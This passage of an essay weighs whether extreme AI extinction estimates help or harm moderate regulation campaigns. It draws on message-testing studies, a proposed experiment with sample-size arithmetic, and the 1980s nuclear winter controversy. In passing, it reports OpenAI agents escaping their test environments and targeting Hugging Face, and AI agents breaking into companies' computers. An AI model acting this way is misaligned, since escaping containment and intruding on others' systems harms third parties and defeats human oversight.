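campaign for a halt: 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 points

The easier measures are better here, but if the chance of a halt were 30%, the campaign for it would be worth 5.4 points and would be the better option. Two people with the same estimate can therefore want different policies because they disagree about what is politically achievable, or about how much the easier measures would achieve. One commenter told MacAskill that his "easier wins" were not wins, because they would not bring the risk of takeover below 50%. Arnold had heard no good argument that a global pause was less achievable than other political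 events once thought impossible.

A moderate would have to explain all this to a legislator, who may assume that people who ask for less are less afraid. Wennerberg didn't make that assumption, but he put Shlegeris, Hubinger and the protesters together under the heading "AI prophets of doom". The AI Futures Project prefers to slow AI down and build superintelligence around 2040, once researchers are confident that it is safe. It also describes a plan to shut development down, which it considers unrealistic. Wennerberg thought the shutdown, the most drastic policy, sounded the most normal because people would go on living and working much as they always had, while the slower route to superintelligence sounded to him like a religious fantasy.

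## What experiments on AI risk messages have measured

The available experiments on AI warnings measure how a message affects its readers. A radical flank effect would appear later, when those readers hear from a more moderate campaigner. A reader might finish an article about extinction more afraid of AI and still dismiss the next person who brings it up. None of the studies in this section varied the stated probability of doom or measured how one speaker's warning changed support for another speaker's proposal, but they can still help narrow down which mechanisms are plausible.

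### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

People who campaign against biased algorithms or misinformation often argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

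Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses.

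Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points out of five. The strongest support for the complaint came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of significance after correction. But in the larger third experiment the same measure rose by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so a fall of much more than 0.2 points is unlikely in that experiment.

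These results are mildly reassuring for moderates who want rules on discrimination or deepfakes, since they don't seem to lose their audience when someone else talks about extinction. The results are less informative for moderates who want a testing law. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies in some of the experiments, but the main article reports only how people judged the risks. The experiments varied the subject of the headlines but did not vary how extreme the person giving the warning was.

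### Which warnings make people act

People can become more concerned about a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They found that extinction was the weakest of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children.

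Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. The other two are from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The result suits a strategy that Seismic's earlier polling had suggested. But the authors believe that the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to come last.

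The researchers tested 18 messages, three for each theme, on 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. This method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. It measures how strong each message is compared with the others, but not how strong any of them is in absolute terms. The test would have produced a ranking of themes whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did, and it had no control group to distinguish these cases.

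In the body of the paper, existential risk ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it came last "across all demographics". Because each theme had only three messages, the results also depend on wording. One badly received line about an AI therapist dragged down the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Their message test didn't compare these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both remind people of death, which counts slightly against the first explanation. Nuclear weapons are more familiar, so the strangeness of death by AI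 may be a bigger obstacle than the reminder of death.

In a preregistered, randomised trial from March 2026, Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction was the weakest message, scoring 14 on the lab's index, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 38 for damage to relationships.

Environmental harm, the most mobilising harm, has a score of 100, and the other scores are best read as relative to it. Extinction's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the scores don't show how large the differences were. Suppose that zero on such an index represents people who read no warning. If reading about environmental harm raised willingness to act by 0.30 standard deviations, a score of 14 would mean a rise of about 0.04. If the environmental rise was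 only 0.10, the rise for extinction would be about 0.01. If zero represents something else, even the ratio of 100 to 14 has no simple meaning.

The trial had an important advantage over the American test because it measured a real action. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a petition for AI regulation by the end. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, planned eight versions of the message. If the final trial used eight and divided people evenly, about 430 people read each version, enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 0.19 standard deviations. Harms with neighbouring scores could therefore have switched ranks by chance, although chance is less likely to explain the gap between first and last.

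The two rankings differ on jobs, which came first in America and well behind the environment in Britain. This may be partly because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include the environment among their themes. Americans may also have more reason to fear unemployment, because their labour protections are weaker.

A message that mobilises few people could still help moderates through contrast, because a legislator can find a testing law mild next to a ban that nobody is marching for. Bargaining depends on mobilisation. If extreme estimates don't get people to sign petitions or turn up at protests, they add little to the pressure on officials to compromise.

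### A script that begins with present harms

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that campaigners combine messages in a sequence. They would start with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then move to emerging problems such as AI models escaping their test environments, then to future catastrophes, and end with specific regulations.

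Engagious, a research firm, tested scripts in late July 2026 and again in mid-August on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage, and the groups then discuss what they heard.

In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents, whose targets included the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

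If that is right, a p(doom) is likely to be less persuasive, because it is also a warning that listeners have to take on trust. They can't check a 95% estimate the way they can check whether a company was hacked. But the incident was one of several changes between rounds. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a weak argument that AI was making people dumber. Engagious didn't randomise people between the scripts, so it can't tell how much each revision contributed.

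The policies in the script were mostly the kind that moderates ask for. They included testing by the Department of Energy, incident reports from AI laboratories, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, chip export controls, state laws and more local control over data centres. In the first round, people supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not constrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which is closer to what Nate Soares wants than to a state disclosure law.

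### Concern, action and support for rules

Concern about an AI risk may not predict protest, though reports on this research sometimes assume that it does. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described a Social Change Lab finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that AI warfare caused the greatest concern and was "therefore the most likely to prompt social movements and protest". The lab's trial gives a reason to doubt this, since environmental harm ranked first for willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

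Support for regulation can also rise slightly without a measurable change in concern or intentions to act, as in Vandeweerdt's British trial.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw advanced AI as riskier were more likely to favour regulating it by slowing its development or banning some of it. Support for both measures was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

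This was a survey at one point in time, so it can't show that frightening people would make them want regulation. But it suggests that if an extreme estimate makes AI seem riskier, and that makes people want more regulation, some of the added support may go to the ban rather than to moderate proposals.

Engagious found that people supported the six policies regardless of their fears. This can be true even though people who see more risk want more rules on average. Someone who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is nonsense, for example, may still want testing because of what chatbots say to teenagers.

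One reader could show all of these results. Suppose a mother in Ohio reads five headlines about extinction. She now thinks it slightly more likely that AI could cause a catastrophe, as in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, but she still finds a message about children more compelling, as in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. She wouldn't go to a protest about extinction, which fits the Social Change Lab trial. She supports incident reporting, as she did before she read the headlines. These studies don't show what she would think of a moderate organisation after reading that a scientist puts the risk at 95%.

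### An experiment that could answer the question

An experiment to isolate the effect of an extreme estimate would first have participants read an article in which an AI researcher warns that AI could cause human extinction. The researcher would give no number in one version, 10% in another, and 95% in a third. Half of the articles would also include a demand for an international halt to AI development, to separate the effect of the policy from that of the number.

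Everyone would then read the same second article, about a different organisation that wants a law requiring companies to test their largest models and report serious incidents. The organisation would neither endorse nor criticise the researcher. The Austrian experiment on climate groups suggests that endorsement or criticism could change the result, so a later study could vary this too.

The delay between the two articles matters because people in most flank experiments read about both groups within minutes. Here, everyone would attend two sessions two weeks apart and read about the testing law in the second. Half would read the researcher's warning in the first session and an unrelated article just before the one on the law. The other half would read the warning and the unrelated article in the opposite order. Since all participants would judge the law at the same time, the effect of a big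 news story between the sessions couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the delay.

Combining three estimates, two demands and two delays gives 12 groups. A thirteenth group would read only unrelated articles before hearing about the law. Without this group, the experiment could not detect a flank effect. For example, support for the law might average 60 points out of 100 after the 95% estimate and 62 after the 10% estimate. If people who read no warning average 55, both researchers helped the moderates, and the more extreme one helped slightly less. If they average 65, both researchers reduced support for the law.

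| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Any warning and no warning | Whether the researcher's presence helps or hurts the moderates |
| 95% and 10% | The effect of a more extreme number |
| 10% and no number | The effect of giving any number |
| Demand for a halt and no demand | The effect of a radical policy |
| Same day and a fortnight apart | Whether the effect fades or changes direction |

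Participants should give their opinions of the law and the organisation before being asked to estimate the risk themselves, because that question could make them think about the researcher's estimate. The session could end with a link to a real petition for a testing law, since expressing support in a survey takes little effort.

### How many people it would need

The required sample depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

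people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of finding an effect that really exists. For an effect of 0.14, the size that Simpson and colleagues found for radical tactics, the result is

2 × 7.84 / 0.0196 = 800

Using their unrounded effect of 0.138 raises this to about 820.

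Each of the 12 groups needs 200 people rather than 800, because each estimate appears in four groups. Everyone who reads the 95% estimate counts towards the comparison with the 10% estimate, whatever else they read and whenever they read it. The 12 groups total 2,400 people, and another 800 who read no warning bring the number to 3,200. If about 81% return for the second session, as in the YouGov survey on Just Stop Oil, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,000.

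Testing whether the effect depends on the delay would mean detecting a difference between two differences, which is noisier than either of them. If the 95% estimate raised support by 0.14 on the same day and had no effect after a fortnight, the test would take four times as many people, or 9,600 across the 12 groups. A reversal from a gain of 0.14 to an equal loss would be much easier to detect, and 2,400 people would be enough.

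However, an effect of 0.14 is probably too much to expect from extreme doom estimates, because radical tactics produced that effect. An estimate is more like a demand than a tactic, and radical demands changed support for the moderates by only about 0.02 in the climate experiment.

| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed per side of a comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 800 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 |
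| 0.07 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 |

An effect that works through fear would also weaken on the way. Suppose a warning raises concern about AI by 0.25 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of concern raises support for a testing law by 0.3. Both figures are assumptions, and the first is fairly generous for one article. The effect on support for the law would be

0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075

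Detecting that would take about 2,800 people on each side of the comparison.

Public support for regulation may also already be too high for messages to raise it much. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, which drew on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, concluded that the British public "has already made up its mind on AI". Trippenbach and colleagues also say the public broadly favours strong regulation. If underlying opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations would raise support for a law from 50% to about 56%, but from 80% to only about 84%. A change would be easier to detect if participants rated how strongly they support the law, or chose between it and other uses of the government's time.

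Even a null result would be useful. With 800 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.1 standard deviations, so a difference near zero would rule out an effect much larger than that in either direction. Neither people who blame extreme estimates for setbacks nor those who credit them with opening up the debate could then claim a large effect on this kind of public opinion.

Legislators would be much harder to study. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, and an experiment comparing two groups of 800 would need more than a fifth of them to take part. Legislative staff, who often decide which campaigners get a meeting, would be easier to recruit, but researchers could probably detect only large effects.

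## The nuclear winter controversy as a precedent

Governments have had to respond to a scientific warning of human extinction before. In 1983, five American scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth, an effect they called nuclear winter. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, said it might end the human species and wanted to cut the world's nuclear arsenals by more than 90%. Other campaigners were asking for much less, so the episode is a chance to study how an extreme warning affected moderates.

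### The calculation

Nuclear explosions over cities start fires, which produce black smoke. If the smoke rises high enough, it spreads around the hemisphere and absorbs sunlight, warming the upper air and leaving the ground cold and dark. Warm air mixes slowly with colder air below it, so the smoke can stay up for months.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the calculation as *Nuclear winter* in Science on 23 December 1983. The group is known as TTAPS, after their initials. They adapted models of volcanic dust and ran them for several dozen possible wars. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs, described five of the wars, including these four:

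| War | Yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities or industry | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Light at a few percent of normal; inland temperatures around −25 °C |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Cold and dark almost as severe |
| Missile silos only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | Cooling of about 10 °C or more, from dust alone |
| "Severe" case | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Light at about 0.1% of normal |

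The result of the second war surprised the scientists most, because that war used less than 1% of the world's arsenals. The result was partly due to every bomb falling on a city. But the scientists also assumed that 3.3% of the material burned in city centres would become smoke, three times the share in the baseline.

Assumptions like this one matter a great deal, because the quantity of smoke is a product of several uncertain numbers:

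smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share that becomes smoke

In the baseline scenario, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, with 100,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, and 1.1% of that fuel becomes about 13 million tonnes of smoke. The suburbs add about 124 million tonnes, for a total of about 137 million. Sagan put the threshold for severe climatic effects at roughly 100 million tonnes, so if half as much had burned, the smoke from cities and suburbs would have fallen below the threshold.

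The model was also one-dimensional, so it followed smoke up and down but not around the globe. Sagan told his readers that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C. He left this correction out of his discussion as a margin of safety. He also left out an effect that could have made the cold last longer.

### Sagan's campaign

Most Americans heard about nuclear winter before scientists could read the paper on it. Sagan described it on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that Sagan told a conference in Washington the next day that he wished it were "only a ghost story". Almost 100 scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting that April, but readers of Parade had to rely on Sagan's account.

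*Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) warned of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species." Sagan admitted that his group might have missed something important, but wrote that scientists seemed to agree on the overall conclusion. The article asked for no particular policy. Sagan made his extreme policy demand in *Foreign Affairs*, whose readers were diplomats and strategists, so the wider public got the extreme prediction without it.

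In the essay, Sagan put the danger threshold at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, those built to reach the other side's homeland. He compared three proposals for reducing the arsenals. A freeze would stop their growth and probably lead to gradual cuts. "Build-down", which let each side modernise its missiles if it retired more warheads than it added, would not bring the total below the threshold until about 2020. "Deep cuts" could bring it below the threshold by 2000.

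Sagan found build-down "too leisurely", though he didn't treat the proposals as rivals. He quoted John Stuart Mill's line that "against a great evil, a small remedy does not produce a small result", by which Mill meant that it produces none. Nate Soares makes a similar complaint about people who fear extinction but ask for annual reports. Such an argument gives moderates a reason to act, but it also implies to their audience that moderate action is useless.

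Sagan knew that officials dismissed such warnings as alarmist, and he accepted that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims, which the calculation was supposed to provide. According to Knoblauch's *Article Review* (2014), he also hired a public relations firm, toured universities, and appeared on television after *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war, to publicize his warning. That appearance alone reached tens of millions of people.

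### Nuclear autumn

Critics attacked both the science and the campaign. In March 1984, John Maddox, the editor of Nature, published an article headlined "Nuclear winter not yet established". The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller didn't deny that the climate might cool but argued that nobody could know, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* In *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the libertarian magazine Reason criticized the publicity, quoting an account of how reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada had needed something new to write about.

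The most influential correction came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate scientists who took the danger seriously. They used a three-dimensional model, in which winds carried heat from the oceans over the land and rain washed out more of the smoke. Their 1986 Foreign Affairs article, *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, reported summer cooling of roughly 10 to 15 °C across the northern mid-latitudes. They thought human extinction extremely unlikely and saw no sharp threshold at which disaster would begin. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

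The new label made a severe danger sound mild. In his Foreign Affairs essay, Sagan had written that a fall of 12 to 15 °C would by itself wipe out wheat and corn production in the United States. Thompson and Schneider also warned that failed harvests could starve people far from the fighting. The first estimate could therefore work against moderates, because a fall of 12 °C sounds like good news only to someone who expected 40 °C.

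### The oil fires in Kuwait

Sagan damaged his credibility in January 1991, during the Gulf War. He warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, debating him on television, expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days.

Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. The smoke turned day into night near the fires and cooled the ground beneath it by several degrees. But little of it reached the stratosphere, where soot can stay for years, and Asia's harvests survived. Sagan later admitted in *The Demon-Haunted World* that his prediction had been wrong.

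The 1991 Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter. They produced much less smoke than Sagan and his colleagues had expected from a nuclear war, and hundreds of separate wells don't heat the air as a burning city does. The fires did show that Sagan had been too confident about how high smoke would rise, which is also one of the main uncertainties in predicting a nuclear winter. Most people who remembered his forecast about the fires would have remembered only that it was wrong.

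### The science since 2007

The nuclear winter theory has held up in later studies. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to study a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the global average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and was still about 4 °C below normal a decade later. The soot lasted because sunlight heated it, which lifted it into the stratosphere. In a separate study that year, Robock, Toon and others found that a war between India and Pakistan using 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the world by more than 1 °C.

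Scientists now disagree mainly about how much soot the fires would send into the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war. They found that very little soot would rise that high, so the climate would hardly change. Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated district had too little to burn.

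Ross attributes such disagreements largely to institutional interests. University scientists usually find severe effects, while weapons scientists, whose laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, question them. This pattern is real but has an important exception. According to the National Security Archive, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, Teller's own laboratory, calculated in 1983 that a nuclear war could reduce sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by at least 90% and lower temperatures over land by up to 30 °C, which was close to the TTAPS figures.

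Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own. It found that researchers poorly understand how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the soot would rise. According to Ross, the studies the committee reviewed largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but they disagree about whether that much would reach it.

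The committee also considered many earlier scenarios outdated because they assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000, the upper end of Sagan's threshold. The academies advised researchers at the launch to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Severe nuclear winter remains a plausible result of a large war, but its probability is unknown.

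### The Pentagon accepts the finding

The Reagan administration accepted that nuclear winter might be real and used it to defend policies it already had. In March 1985, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, delivered a report on the subject that Congress had required, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). Its policy part has sections on deterrence, new strategic weapons, arms reductions and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for shooting down missiles.

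Badash (2009), summarising his history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, writes that the Reagan administration argued its arms build-up and SDI would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter. He concludes that the administration "co-opted" the idea.

The argument works because the danger has two parts:

P(nuclear winter) = P(nuclear war) × P(nuclear winter if there is a war)

Teller questioned how likely a nuclear war was to cause a nuclear winter. Weinberger did not need to dispute that, because he could say that his weapons were making war less likely. The logic is sound, but it needs evidence that more weapons have this effect, and the discovery of nuclear winter provided none.

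Sagan had foreseen the claim about missile defence. He wrote that even optimists expected 5% to 30% of attacking missiles to get through, which could be enough to cause a nuclear winter because the arsenals were so large. If 5% of the superpowers' 18,000 strategic warheads reached their targets, there would be 900 explosions, well within the range he considered dangerous. He also predicted that some people would use nuclear winter to argue for new weapons, such as small, accurate warheads that burrow underground and start few fires.

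At a congressional hearing that month, Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used its study to justify existing policies instead of reconsidering them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reports that he would have given the study a "D" in his graduate seminar, or perhaps a C minus if he were in a good mood.

Moderates had made some small gains, however. The US government planned to spend about $5.5 million on nuclear winter research in 1986, up from $3.5 million the year before, and the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called the theory plausible and recommended continued oversight. Research funding and a compulsory report are much like the disclosure measures that moderates in AI safety ask for. According to Badash, budget cuts later hit the research, and the compulsory report changed no weapons programme.

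### What Reagan and Gorbachev said

Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview on 11 February 1985, shortly before the Pentagon's report came out. A reporter had asked whether SDI would protect cities or only missile sites. Reagan replied that "a great many reputable scientists" thought a nuclear war might have no winner, because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it." He recalled a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do, and said nuclear winter was "possible." He then returned to his case for missile defence (Reagan Library transcript, 1985).

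Reagan had heard the warning and took it fairly seriously, but he used it to support a programme he had announced seven months before Sagan's article. In the same interview he said he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether, which on paper went further than Sagan, who would have kept enough warheads for deterrence. Sagan was radical compared with supporters of a freeze or build-down, and Reagan's defence officials saw him as radical too, but he was less obviously radical compared with Reagan himself.

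Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, gave nuclear winter more credit. At a 1988 meeting with Reagan, he named Sagan as a major influence, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned World About Nuclear Winter*. In 2000 he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act (Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*).

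Gorbachev could have learned about the science early through the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Sagan's 1983 essay thanks Velikhov for helping to organise independent Soviet calculations, and the American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* that Velikhov was advising Gorbachev by 1985 (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021).

But Gorbachev made both statements after the first big treaty, and both to Americans. He made the second in an interview about the environment, when he was running an environmental organisation. He told PBS in another interview that he had shown Margaret Thatcher a diagram of 1,000 squares in December 1984, each standing for a thousandth of the world's nuclear weapons. His point was that the two arsenals could destroy mankind 1,000 times over, which doesn't depend on the effects of smoke.

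### Other reasons for the treaties

Arms control eventually succeeded. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. A treaty cutting strategic weapons followed in 1991. The world now has around 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

The American position in the INF agreement predates the theory of nuclear winter. Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, almost two years before the Parade article. Soviet policy didn't soften quickly either. Soviet scientists were running their own nuclear winter models in 1983, but three weeks after Sagan's announcement, Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks to protest new American missiles in Europe.

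The freeze movement was also well under way by then. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on interviews with former officials to argue that the administration took office with little interest in arms control and that critics of the arms race changed its policy. Research on nuclear winter may have helped those critics, but it can't have started their movement.

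The autumn of 1983 was frightening for other reasons. In September the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. In November a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it was cover for a real attack. Reagan saw *The Day After* about three weeks before Sagan's article appeared, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. With so many alarming events in a few months, nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them on him.

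The strongest rival explanation is Gorbachev. Talks restarted in the month he took office, and he made the major concessions. The Soviet economy was failing and could not support the arms race, and from April 1986 he also had to deal with the Chernobyl disaster.

Historians disagree about how much influence the nuclear winter theory had. Badash concluded that it did little to shape policy. Paul Rubinson, who also used Soviet documents, found a larger effect in the Soviet Union. Congress largely ignored Sagan, but according to Knoblauch, Rubinson thinks some Soviet leaders listened and lists the theory among many causes of the Cold War's end. Soviet dissidents also used the theory. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of the independent Moscow Trust Group, demonstrated to publicise nuclear winter, and the authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". Because the government was reluctant to inform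 its own people about nuclear winter, the theory became a symbol of free speech.

Even if Rubinson is right, most of this influence wasn't a radical flank effect. Gorbachev said the models had persuaded him that nuclear war would be worse than he had thought. He didn't say Sagan had made other arms controllers look reasonable, and nothing in the historians' accounts suggests that officials turned to the freeze or build-down to avoid Sagan's deeper cuts. The case for a positive effect through contrast or bargaining is therefore very weak.

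### Damaged scientists and damaged policies

The scientists' reputations did suffer, Sagan's in particular. Rubinson notes that two of Sagan's biographers treated the campaign as an embarrassing misadventure. An article from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, later described him as brilliant "but also highly political". Sagan drew such judgements because he was already a television celebrity, openly opposed Reagan's policies, and published his conclusions in a popular magazine first. He might have met much of the same hostility even if he had predicted a milder winter.

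There is little sign that this hurt moderate arms control. The treaties came after the nuclear autumn revision and Teller's attacks. Supporters of arms control also didn't need nuclear winter to be true. Sagan cited a World Health Organization estimate that a nuclear war could kill 1.1 billion people directly, a danger people could fear without trusting a climate model. The journalist Andrew Revkin thinks the idea had already had its effect by the time the milder results arrived (The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War*, 2016), though he also says the National Academy of Sciences accepted the theory as fact, when the academy had only called it plausible and stressed the uncertainties.

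Planning for nuclear winter itself suffered. Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a research laboratory that works for the US military, found that the theory has had little or no effect on the country's nuclear strategy. Many leaders who think about it at all dismiss it as a hypothesis that scientists debunked in the late 1980s. They are wrong, but scientists did cut the estimated cooling from 40 °C to about 12 °C and later made a failed forecast about Kuwait, and it is easy to remember those events as a refutation.

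Lost credibility only partly explains the neglect of nuclear winter. The laboratory's analysts give two main reasons, neither of which depends on doubting the science. One country can do only so much by itself to reduce the danger, and the side that seems more afraid of nuclear winter may be at a disadvantage in a crisis.

### Comparing nuclear winter with p(doom)

TTAPS made a conditional prediction from a physical model, so other scientists could change an assumption and run the calculation again. When Thompson and Schneider got a milder result, they could attribute the difference to winds, oceans and rain. A p(doom), by contrast, is usually a personal judgement. If Soares says 95% and William MacAskill says 1–40%, they can argue about their reasons, but nobody can rerun Soares's estimate with one number changed to find out where they disagree.

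This makes an extreme AI estimate harder to correct and may also make it less persuasive to officials. The Pentagon funded research on nuclear winter, and Soviet scientists repeated the calculations, because they had something specific to check. Gorbachev credited models made by scientists on both sides, so his testimony is poor evidence that a 95% estimate with no model behind it would impress a head of government.

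The lesson of Kuwait applies mainly to forecasts with dates. Nobody can refute a 95% chance of extinction with no deadline while people are still alive, but anyone can check the AI Futures Project's prediction that AI will match the employees of an AI laboratory during 2027. If it fails, critics will probably use the failure against every warning about AI. But if AI reached that level later than predicted, the delay would be little evidence about the danger of superintelligence, just as the Kuwaiti oil fires were little evidence about the effects of burning cities.

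Weinberger's response applies best to AI. Soares and Yudkowsky's thesis covers only superintelligence built with current techniques, so an official can accept it and still reject a ban by promising that his own country will find better techniques and build superintelligence first. He can then present faster development as a safety measure, as Weinberger did with new missiles. The fear of looking more worried than a rival also exists in AI, where a government may think slowing down would only help its competitors.

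In one respect, campaigners for AI regulation are in a weaker position than the arms controllers were. Most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and voters feared nuclear war before they had heard of nuclear winter. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so people who stop believing it could cause extinction may have less reason to worry about it. A testing law is easier to defend if its supporters can also point to dangers that are easier to demonstrate, such as AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

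## Whether alarm caused the shift from Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Fifteen months later they met in Paris, mostly to discuss how to benefit from AI. Some critics think that talk of extinction in 2023 provoked a reaction that pushed safety off the international agenda. If they are right, extreme claims greatly harmed moderates, because moderate proposals for testing and disclosure lost ground too.

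Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made the claim most directly in Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year. She wrote that "AI doomers" had gone too far in 2023 and this explained "why it backfired in 2024". Her examples included Dan Hendrycks's 80% estimate and a statement by Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture that he didn't expect humanity to survive the century.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, gives a milder version. He thinks policymakers were "embarrassed to be seen validating these science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them completely, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety", which let them work on cyberattacks and disinformation while placating people who feared extinction. He saw Paris as a chance to drop the extinction part for good.

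### What governments signed

The Bletchley text was already moderate, and it was not binding. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) never mentions extinction. Its signatories said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control. They agreed to study these risks together, develop policies suited to each country, and support "pro-innovation" regulation. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

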